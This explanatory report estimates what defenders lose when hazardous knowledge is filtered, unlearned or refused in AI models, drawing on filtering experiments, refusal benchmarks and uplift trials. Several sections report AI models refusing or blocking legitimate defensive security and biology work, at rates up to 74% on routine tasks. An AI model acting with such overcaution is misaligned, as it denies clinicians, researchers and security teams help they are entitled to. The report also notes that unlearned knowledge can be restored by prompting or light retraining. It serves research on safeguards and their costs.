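# Valuing the Defensive Capability Lost When Hazardous Knowledge Is Removed from AI Models

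## What is lost when hazardous knowledge is taken out of an AI model, and why put a value on it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn biology, chemistry and computer security from enormous collections of text. Some of that knowledge could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Most safeguards try to stop a model from sharing hazardous knowledge. Knowledge removal is more drastic because it leaves the model without that knowledge. Doctors, outbreak investigators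 and security analysts need much of the same knowledge for their own work, so removal can also make the model less useful to them. Valuing this loss means estimating its size in a unit such as lives, healthy years or money, so that a developer or a government can compare it with the harm that removal prevents.

### Dual-use knowledge

Dual-use knowledge can be used both to protect people and to harm them deliberately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two medical examples in its post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

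In the vaccine case, the beneficial and harmful uses share a procedure, while in the captopril case they share an understanding of how a toxin acts on the body. Deleting only texts that discuss weapons would leave this shared knowledge in place, along with some of the risk. A developer who deletes more widely will also remove some medical knowledge.

The same problem is even clearer in computer security, where defenders and attackers can ask the same question in the same words. An analyst who has found malicious software on a server may ask how it survives a restart, and someone who wants to write such software would ask the same thing. Bengio and colleagues note that both defensive and offensive tools rely on automated vulnerability discovery, the search for exploitable flaws in software, and that overly broad restrictions could slow defensive technology and weaken national security.

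### Removal, refusal and fallback

Developers have two main ways to remove knowledge. The first is data filtering, in which the developer leaves hazardous text out of the data used for the model's initial training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. A simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which the team had compiled from some 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, and kept any document with fewer than two matches. The rest went to a classifier, a small AI model that estimated how likely each document was to be unsafe and discarded those above a threshold. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had caught, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, choosing to filter too much rather than too little. Because "pathogen" was a blocked term, this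 rule could plausibly discard a harmless guideline on hospital infections. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. However, the team left virology and medical genetics out of the tests on unrelated subjects because both fields overlap heavily with the hazardous material, and most of the defensive value would lie in that overlap.

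The other method, unlearning, alters an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two ways to do this. One is further training that overwrites the knowledge, and the other is changing how the model stores and reaches it internally. Circuit breaking, an unlearning technique that O'Brien and colleagues tested alongside filtering, retrains the model so that hazardous text sets off internal activity unrelated to what it set off before, while ordinary text is processed much as it was. Unlearning is more precise than training a new model, but the Forum warns that clever prompting, or a little extra training on a small dataset, can bring the knowledge back. It can also make a model worse at using information that an honest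 user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer to a question, the filtered models answered well, but the circuit-broken models still did badly. A virologist who pastes a paper into the conversation may therefore get useful help from a filtered model and little from a circuit-broken one.

A refusal leaves the knowledge in the model. The model declines a request it might well be able to answer, either because the developer trained it to decline or because a separate classifier flagged the request. In a fallback, the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, sending requests flagged by its biology classifiers to Claude Opus 5. At launch, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5, but it has since loosened the rule. After a fallback, the user still gets an answer, so the loss is the difference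 in quality between the two models' answers.

A developer can lift a refusal for some users and keep it for everyone else, whereas removed knowledge is missing for everyone who uses that model, including verified vaccine researchers. This difference is important for valuation. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5.1, while security professionals and life scientists whom the company has vetted can apply for Mythos 5.1, which permits more of their work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, and the company concedes there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

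The contrast between filtering and refusals is not absolute. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use material and give only trusted users access, since filtered models can use what they read. A developer could also keep an unfiltered version for vetted users, but would have to train and secure a second model. Developers that rely on refusals lift them for far fewer people than need it. At release, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of organisations in the United States, and OpenAI's programme is for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. A small clinic outside the United States without such an agreement would qualify for neither.

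### Refusal data as a proxy

Most of the data on lost help concern refusals, because refusals are easy to count. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models studied refused 12.2% of them, including 34.3% of those for analyzing malicious software and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them. The team also counted vague, generic answers as refusals, which seems right if the question is whether the defender got help. But the models date from 2024 and the defenders were students, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often models refuse professional teams today.

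Refusal data can either understate or overstate the loss from removing hazardous knowledge. Refusals depend strongly on wording. Requests that mentioned the user's authority to do the work (for instance, "I'm on the blue team") were refused 21.8% of the time, and the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed those phrases. A defender can often rephrase a refused request and try again, but no rephrasing recovers a fact that a model never learned, so refusal data understate the loss in this respect. They overstate it where a classifier or a cautious model refuses requests that need no hazardous knowledge, which a model with filtered training data would have answered.

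Removing knowledge may also cause a different kind of loss than refusing to share it. When a model refuses, the user can see that and knows to look elsewhere. A model that lacks the knowledge may simply answer wrongly, and Bengio and colleagues report that even leading models still give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates. Removal would then lead to some mistakes, whereas refusals would mostly waste time. Nobody has yet measured how the two compare for the same group of professionals.

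### Who bears the loss

Clinicians, public-health laboratories, security teams and researchers are the first to be affected. As of August 2026, Anthropic was still sending Fable 5 requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and said that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. The lost help can be considerable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting a virology laboratory procedure. A laboratory whose test keeps failing during an outbreak would want that help, as would someone trying to grow a virus to cause harm.

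Most of the harm may fall on the people these users protect, such as a patient whose diagnosis comes late or the customers of a company that takes a week longer to expel an intruder. These people never send the model a request, so they do not appear in logs of refused or badly answered questions. Attackers may lose less than defenders. Campbell and colleagues stress that attackers can turn to models without safeguards, while defenders inside organisations have to use the approved ones. This applies to removal too, as long as another capable model still has the knowledge.

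Some of what is lost is protection against the threat that motivated the removal. Bengio and colleagues expect AI that helps detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs to be a key defence against biological attack, given the limits of current safeguards. A developer who removes virology from a model to keep it from attackers also gives up part of that defence.

### Why the two sides need a common unit

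Suppose that filtering lowers a model's score on a virology test from 70% to 50% and prevents two expected deaths a year from bioterrorism. (Both figures are invented.) One cannot subtract deaths from percentage points. The score does not measure how often people ask such questions at work, or how a wrong answer affects a patient. It is also an unreliable measure of knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score about 25%.

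The estimate of deaths is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues name the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons. Studies of actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and they face legal and ethical limits. This is a better reason to use wide ranges and say plainly which numbers are assumptions than to decline to estimate, because a developer who filters the data, or decides against it, has already acted as though one side outweighed the other. Anthropic defended its early restrictions on the ground that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That may well have been the right call, but judging it also requires knowing how likely the catastrophe is, how much the restrictions lower that likelihood, and what is lost in the meantime.

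No study has yet traced a removal decision through every step from the change in an AI model to a total in lives or money. Any such total therefore combines measured figures, estimates from modeling the situation, and assumptions, and it is of little use unless the reader can tell them apart.

Suppose a public-health laboratory is trying to identify the virus behind an outbreak, using an AI model that has lost most of its knowledge of virology. The loss is measured against what would have happened without the removal. If the laboratory takes five days with the restricted model and would have taken three with the unrestricted one, the loss is two days. A substitute is whatever a user turns to when the model cannot help, such as another model, a colleague or a search engine. If a call to a specialist laboratory saves a day and a half, the residual loss is half a day.

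Expected value accounts for uncertainty by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If there is a 1-in-50 chance each year that the lost half-day lets an outbreak kill 100 more people, the expected loss is two deaths a year. The same arithmetic applies to misuse. Cutting the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 200,000 people by 1 in 100,000 saves two expected lives a year, so the two sides are equal on this measure. Many people would still fear the rare catastrophe more than the smaller, more frequent loss, and expected value alone gives that fear no extra weight.

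Counting deaths is a crude way to measure harm because it ignores illness and treats a death at 20 the same as a death at 90. Health economists therefore use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. A treatment that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years yields two QALYs. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) instead counts healthy years lost. Someone who lives five years with a condition that has a severity weight of 0.2 and then dies 20 years early loses one year to illness and 20 to death, or 21 DALYs. Although one scale counts years gained and the other years lost, they use different weights, so analysts should not treat them as interchangeable.

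Stolen data and wasted research hours are measured in money or time, so they fit neither health scale. To compare these losses with deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life. The VSL tends to rise with income, so a value derived in a rich country can mislead if applied unchanged in a poor one. At $10 million per death, the laboratory's two expected deaths a year come to $20 million, which can be compared with the cost of a breached network or a delayed research project.

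## How large are the capability gaps that have been measured?

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful text out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged the result. The capability gap, meaning the difference in performance on a task between a restricted model and the same model unrestricted, is therefore not public for the models people use at work. Measuring it requires training the same model twice, with and without the hazardous material, and researchers have published such comparisons only for small models. For the large commercial models, they have counted refusals instead.

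### Filtering text

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which is small by current standards. The filtered and unfiltered versions had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so any difference between them should come from the filter.

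The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. That score was barely better than always picking the longest answer, which left little measurable knowledge for a filter to remove. The team therefore built two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other, with 1,076 questions, hides the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Filtered models fell to chance on the version without options. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but kept more knowledge than the circuit-broken models.

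The abilities the models kept matter as much for valuation as those they lost. The team tested the models on 53 subjects outside biology, on school and college biology, and on three tests of reading and common sense, and found only minor effects on general ability. The results don't show what a hospital virologist would lose, because the tests didn't cover virology. Nor do they show what a larger model would lose. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory procedures better than most specialists could lose far more than one that scores 50% on a multiple-choice test. The researchers also didn't train the models to hold a conversation, so nobody could have tested them on realistic work.

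Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to measuring a loss that a doctor would recognise, because they removed medical knowledge. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They used a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on data with whole documents removed.

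The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. Their scores in science subjects outside biology and medicine stayed about the same, and token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly. Rathi and Radford also asked health questions that people commonly type into search engines and had another AI model grade the answers. Token filtering made correct answers about ten times rarer according to the main text and up to twenty times rarer according to a figure caption, a difference the paper does not explain. Filtering by document lowered performance less.

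Removal may cause mistakes as well as delays, because some filtered models gave false answers. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria. Some gave answers unrelated to the question, which a user would notice, but others wrote mostly coherent sentences that were entirely false and that a patient could easily believe. Developers may be able to prevent some of this with further training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions, the models that had never seen medical tokens learned to do so about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, and they still answered ordinary requests. The models with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Even the better models had trouble telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably could not teach them to refuse questions about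 one and attempt the other.

A filter aimed at weapons would remove much less medicine than this experiment did. The experiment shows how thoroughly a model loses a subject that the filter covers, but the clinical loss from a real filter would depend on how much clinical text it caught. Rathi and Radford's other experiments suggest that it could catch a good deal. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they added errors on purpose. A developer can make up for a poor classifier by setting it to remove anything doubtful. This worked in their tests, but the more text they removed, the worse the models became at everything, including the subjects they were meant to keep.

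The gap also grew with the size of the model. When medical tokens were replaced in the training data, Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. They caution that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn from the few medical passages that slip through or from a search tool. If it doesn't reverse, an equally thorough filter would cause a larger gap in a leading model than the published ones.

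### Filtering viral proteins

Developers also filter the data for specialised biological models. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. A vaccine designer might use one to predict how a mutation will change a viral protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained these models on data with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

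One of their tests compared the model's ranking of mutations with rankings from laboratory experiments. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. When the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data of the 3-billion-parameter model, its average correlation fell by 0.124 over 31 viral experiments but barely changed over 186 experiments on other proteins. The fall on viral proteins was 0.068 at 650 million parameters and was not statistically significant in the smaller models. The loss grew with size because the unfiltered models' correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, while the filtered models' rose by only 0.071. In a separate test of predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other, filtering lowered the largest model's score on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage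 points.

The average loss on mutations combines very different results for different virus families. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation dropped by 0.342 over six experiments. For the flaviviruses, which include dengue and Zika, it dropped by 0.294, but there were only three experiments and the true change could be zero. For influenza's family it barely changed, dropping by 0.018. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so they had the most to lose there. They also chose a model family that does relatively poorly on viruses compared with other protein models, so the small loss on influenza may just mean that these models were not very useful for it in the first place.

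Narrow filters caused most of the loss that wide ones did. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing only human-infecting viruses took out 0.11% of the training entries and raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, the usual unit of prediction error for such models. Removing 42 times as many entries raised the error by 0.161 nats, only about 1.6 times as much. The narrow filter removed data on the viruses that matter most in human medicine. But the loss mostly stayed within the filtered viral families, so a team working on other families would notice little difference.

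Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original models of this kind. They expect that longer training would widen the gaps. They also say no one can yet convert a change in correlation into a change in biological risk. It is also unknown how many weeks a vaccine project loses when its model ranks mutations somewhat worse. A laboratory with the withheld sequences and the skill to retrain the model could restore most of the lost performance for under $80 of computing time.

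### Refusals in computer security

In the study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused 12.2% of legitimate requests on average, but the rate varied widely by model and task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 6.6%. System hardening and malware analysis had the highest refusal rates, followed by vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response (investigating and containing an attack) at 18.9%. Models refused no requests for log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with hacking. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

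Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with a program that searched each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to". To check the program, three of them read 200 answers. The program flagged 50% as refusals, the readers judged 35% to be refusals, and the two agreed on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that about 65 of the program's 100 flags were correct and that it missed about 5 refusals among the other 100 answers. The researchers conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, which is probably right for the tasks with the highest rates. If the same error rates applied to system hardening, for example, the true refusal rate would be about 31% instead of the reported 43.8%.

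The effect of the program's errors on the overall rate is less clear. Campbell and colleagues describe the 200 answers as a random sample, but the program flagged about 12% of the full set, and the sample probably contained a far higher share of flagged answers. If they drew half the sample from flagged answers and half from the others, the false alarms and missed refusals would roughly cancel out across the whole dataset, and the overall rate would stay near 12%.

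The study's methods section also mentions a correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but the paper never reports the result. That number would have been the most useful one for valuation because it bears on whether refusals made the defenders do worse. The paper doesn't show whether a student who was refused help lost the server or found the command in a manual a minute later. Each conversation also consisted of a single request.

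*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 430 pieces of software with known flaws. For each piece of software, it separately asked the model to find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that an attacker could use. The study counted every request for an explanation as safe and every request for an exploit as risky. Because a proof of concept can help either attackers or defenders, three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack, and the study counted scores of 1 and 2 as safe.

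Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through a provider's service, refused every request for a proof of concept, including all 157 that the experts had rated as safe. When requests for explanations are counted too, these models refused 28% to 62% of safe requests. GPT-6 Astra was the most helpful of these and refused only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the most. Its overall rate implies that, besides every proof of concept, it refused about 209 of the 430 explanations, which programmers need in order to fix flaws.

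The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused between zero and ten of the 1,290 requests. Of the tasks whose answers the researchers could check automatically, they solved 62% to 68% of the safe ones, more than any closed model, and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. Defenders who are allowed to use these models can substitute them for a closed model, but attackers can use them too.

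The percentages overstate how much some of these refusals would hinder a user. When Opus 5.5's safeguards passed a request to the less capable Opus 5, Saebo and colleagues recorded a refusal and stopped, although a real user would have received an answer. The line between safe and risky is also uncertain. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and their scores fell on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time. This uncertainty affects the proofs of concept but not the explanations, which the researchers always counted as safe.

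In the closed models, 99.5% of the refusals came from the provider's filters or from fallbacks, so these figures have little to do with the models' abilities. A provider could restore help for a particular customer by switching off the filters. Explaining the purpose of a request did not help, at least with Opus 5.5. On a subset of 50 tasks, it complied with 53.4% of safe requests when the user gave no context and 37.0% when the user said the work was for a lab assignment. Claims of authorisation also backfired with the older models in Campbell and colleagues' study.

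There is also one case from a real emergency. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work during its response, so it switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. A hospital in the same position might not have had a substitute model or the staff to run one.

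### Refusals in biology

Developers advertise fewer wrong refusals with each new model, but *RefusalBench* (2026) points out that these claims have had no shared evidence behind them for scientific tasks. Outside researchers have since published such evidence, and their results vary widely with the task.

For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts. Of these, 144 are harmless biology questions that a model should answer, some of them close to dangerous topics. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* summarizes the results for 52 models. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question. Many answered all of them, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. Most of the wrong refusals were of questions close to dangerous topics, and few were of ordinary biology questions. These results are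 less reassuring for an outbreak investigator than for a student, because her questions are more likely to be close to dangerous topics, and a score averaged over all 144 prompts will understate how often she is refused.

It also leaves out some legitimate users. A model should refuse the remaining 398 prompts when they come from the general public, but 149 of them concern dual-use research, such as methods for engineering viruses in general or for measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers answer these for verified researchers. A virologist without verified access loses that help, yet the benchmark scores each refusal she receives as correct. Refusing her may be the right policy, but the valuation should still include the loss.

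SecureBio also found that refusal rates can change within months. While the team was finishing the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, with no effect on its answers to harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period. A valuation that uses refusal rates should therefore give the test date as well as the model name.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, found much higher refusal rates when they gave models whole tasks instead of questions. They took 61 routine analyses from published research and asked AI agents to carry them out with data files and software tools. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks. Anthropic's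 Opus models refused most often. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model declined another 4%. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than a second set of 46 tasks that concealed a real hazard, for instance in an attached protein file.

The gap between a 75% floor on harmless questions and a 74% refusal rate on published research comes partly from the choice of tasks. Wintermute and colleagues picked routine dual-use work, rich in words like "pathogen", and they don't claim that an ideal model would accept all of it. A biologist analysing plant genes would meet far fewer refusals. Agents are also more exposed, because a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. The team comes mostly from two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, and ran the tests on LatchBio's platform, so an independent repetition would be useful. Even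 so, these tasks are closer than single questions to the work of a laboratory developing antivenoms or vaccines, and they are probably the better guide to what such a laboratory would lose.

None of the studies in the table measured the gap in hours, days or errors, the units an analyst would need to compute an annual loss in lives or money.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Who would lose out | What the figure leaves open |
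|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering brought hazardous-biology scores down to chance when the models saw no answer options, with minor effects on general tests. | Virologists and outbreak investigators | The loss in virology and medical genetics, and the loss in larger models |
| Rathi and Radford | Text models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering out medicine left medical exam scores near chance and made correct health answers 10 to 20 times rarer. | Clinicians and patients | How much medicine a filter aimed at weapons would remove |
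| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Correlation with laboratory results on viral mutations fell by 0.124 in the largest. | Vaccine designers and people who track new variants | Whether a worse ranking of mutations delays any project |
| Campbell and colleagues | Three models from 2024. They refused 12.2% of 2,390 defensive requests, and 43.8% of those for system hardening. | Security teams under attack | Whether the refused teams did worse, and how often current models refuse |
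| Saebo and colleagues | Ten newer models. Five of the seven closed ones refused 28% to 62% of safe security requests. | Security analysts and software maintainers | What the fallback answers were worth, and how much time the refusals cost |
| SecureBio | 52 models. The lowest score on 144 harmless biology prompts was 75%, and many models answered all of them. | Students, clinicians and researchers with questions near the risk boundary | The quality of the answers, and the loss to legitimate researchers without verified access |
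| Wintermute and colleagues | 16 combinations of model and software. They refused 7% to 74% of 61 routine research tasks. | Biologists who work with AI agents | How often such tasks come up in an ordinary week |

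## How does a measured gap become lost hours, delays and errors?

Refusal rates and test scores describe a model, but the loss falls on people doing particular jobs. To convert one into the other, an analyst has to know how many people use the model, how often the restriction gets in their way, how much worse the work then goes, and how much of the damage they can repair by other means. The annual loss formula multiplies these quantities by the value of each unit lost:

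L = N × q × g × k × v

The annual loss is N × q × g × k × v. N is the number of users, and q is the number of tasks per user per year that the restriction affects. The capability gap per task, g, is measured in hours, days or errors rather than test points. The share of that gap that substitutes do not recover is k, which is 1 when nothing else helps and 0 when a substitute is just as good. The value of one hour, day or error is v, and leaving it out gives the loss in those units instead of in money. If 200 virologists each meet ten affected tasks a year, lose three hours on each, and recover two-thirds of that time by asking colleagues, together they lose 200 × 10 × 3 × 1/3 = 2,000 hours a year.

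Because the terms multiply, a percentage error in any of them produces the same percentage error in the result. Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half of the affected tasks have a gap of one hour and k = 0.1, while the other half have a gap of nine hours and k = 0.9. Multiplying the average gap of five hours by the average k of 0.5 gives a loss of 2.5 hours per task. The actual average loss is 4.1 hours, because the tasks with the largest gaps are also the hardest to do any other way. An analyst who suspects this pattern should calculate the loss for each kind of task separately and then add the results.

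### Users and affected tasks

The number of people in a profession is too high a value for N, because someone who would never have used the model loses nothing when it gets worse. Usage also varies among people who do use the model. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study by Singh and colleagues in which 45 security analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 requests over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. About 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, and only some of the analysts kept using the model regularly. The data come from a single organisation.

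Usage can also change quickly. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built inside a university's security operations centre, the team that watches its network for attacks. The assistant looks up the evidence on an alert and drafts a report, and a human analyst decides what to do. Analysts used it on almost none of their tickets in the first four weeks and on about 48% in the last four. An estimate of q from the spring of 2026 would have been badly out of date by the summer.

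But most of those tickets would not count towards q, because checking which device used an internet address, or whether anyone has reported that address as malicious, takes little knowledge of how to attack a computer. Professionals may be least willing to hand over the tasks that do take such knowledge. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 practitioners valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports but judged incident analysis not yet feasible, citing the models' limited technical depth and lack of knowledge about the practitioners' organisations. For teams like theirs, q could be small today and grow as the models improve.

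Refusal rates can help estimate q. If a model refuses 10% of malware questions and a team asks 500 a year, 50 tasks are affected. The analyst must then define g as the time lost on a refused task, because using the average loss over all 500 questions would count the refusal rate twice.

### From a test score to time and errors

The link between a score and working time depends on how people use the answers. Suppose an analyst asks the model, checks the answer, and does the job by hand if the answer is wrong. If p is the chance of a correct answer, c the time spent asking and checking, and m the time the job takes by hand, the expected time is

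T = c + (1 − p) × m

The time lost to a given drop in accuracy depends on how long it takes to check the model's answers. In an example with invented figures, checking takes 10 minutes and doing the task by hand takes 60. With a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected time is 28 minutes. If removal lowers its accuracy to 50%, the expected time rises to 40 minutes, so g is 12 minutes. If checking takes 35 minutes instead, the expected time is 53 minutes with the better model and 65 with the weaker one. After removal, the analyst therefore stops using the model and works by hand for 60 minutes, losing only seven. If checking takes 45 minutes, working by hand is faster than using either model, so removal adds no time.

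Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used an assistant more once they could check its findings more easily. When it reported findings only as text, analysts were reluctant to accept them even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then had the assistant attach screenshots of the pages it consulted. Analysts used it on three tickets before the change and on 105 in the nine weeks after. Screenshots can show that a lookup took place, but not that an explanation of how a piece of malware works is correct, so checking probably takes longer on the tasks that removal affects most.

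The calculation also assumes that the analyst notices every wrong answer. If one wrong answer in ten slips through, the fall from 70% to 50% raises the share of tasks that end in an unnoticed error from 3% to 5%. The time lost falls slightly, to just under 11 minutes, because the analyst doesn't redo work that looks finished. Counting only hours would make the missed errors look like an improvement, so a full valuation has to count errors separately.

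Direct measurements of time would be better than a model of it, but they are scarce. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their assistant saved its three main users, all analysts, 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. With the assistant, the analysts' median times ranged from 7.6 to 20.6 minutes per ticket. The researchers had no records of work without it, so they relied on the analysts' own estimates, which are easy to get wrong. One analyst estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes without the assistant and a complex one took 20 to 30, but had a median time of 20.6 minutes with it. Whether that analyst saved any time depends on how many of the tickets were complex.

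The saving is also measured against having no assistant, whereas removal would usually leave the analyst with a weaker one. Comparing a model with no model therefore normally gives an upper limit for g, unless the weaker model's fabricated answers are so convincing that its users would do better without it.

### When a better score does not help in the laboratory

In biology, correct answers from an AI model may not lead to better results in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet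 alone. The AI companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so the participants using the models had more help than the public would have had.

The main test was whether participants could complete a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

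The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others) and did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean some harm, to 2.62, which would be a benefit large enough to matter.

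Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when the work stayed on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high, although the paper calls it 4.16 times, a figure that compares the odds of a correct answer. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists without it.

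The models in the two studies were of similar age, so they probably don't explain the difference in results. In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues' participants also had to keep cells free of contamination, judge by eye whether they were healthy, and choose the right materials from a long list. The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked for DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because many of these skills are easier to learn by watching.

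An analyst who used Zhang and colleagues' result to estimate what a laboratory would lose from removal would probably have greatly overestimated the loss. The result is a better guide to work done entirely on a computer, such as analysing a viral genome. Automation may narrow the difference between computer and laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. A laboratory with such a robot depends less on its staff's manual skill, so it could lose more if the model's knowledge were removed.

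### Novices and experts

Both studies recruited novices because they were designed mainly to test whether AI would help an inexperienced person do something dangerous. But most people who would lose defensive help are trained. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes a similar view, but expects experts to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than basic competence. If so, losing the model's help would slow their work, and a trial that counted only completed projects could miss that loss.

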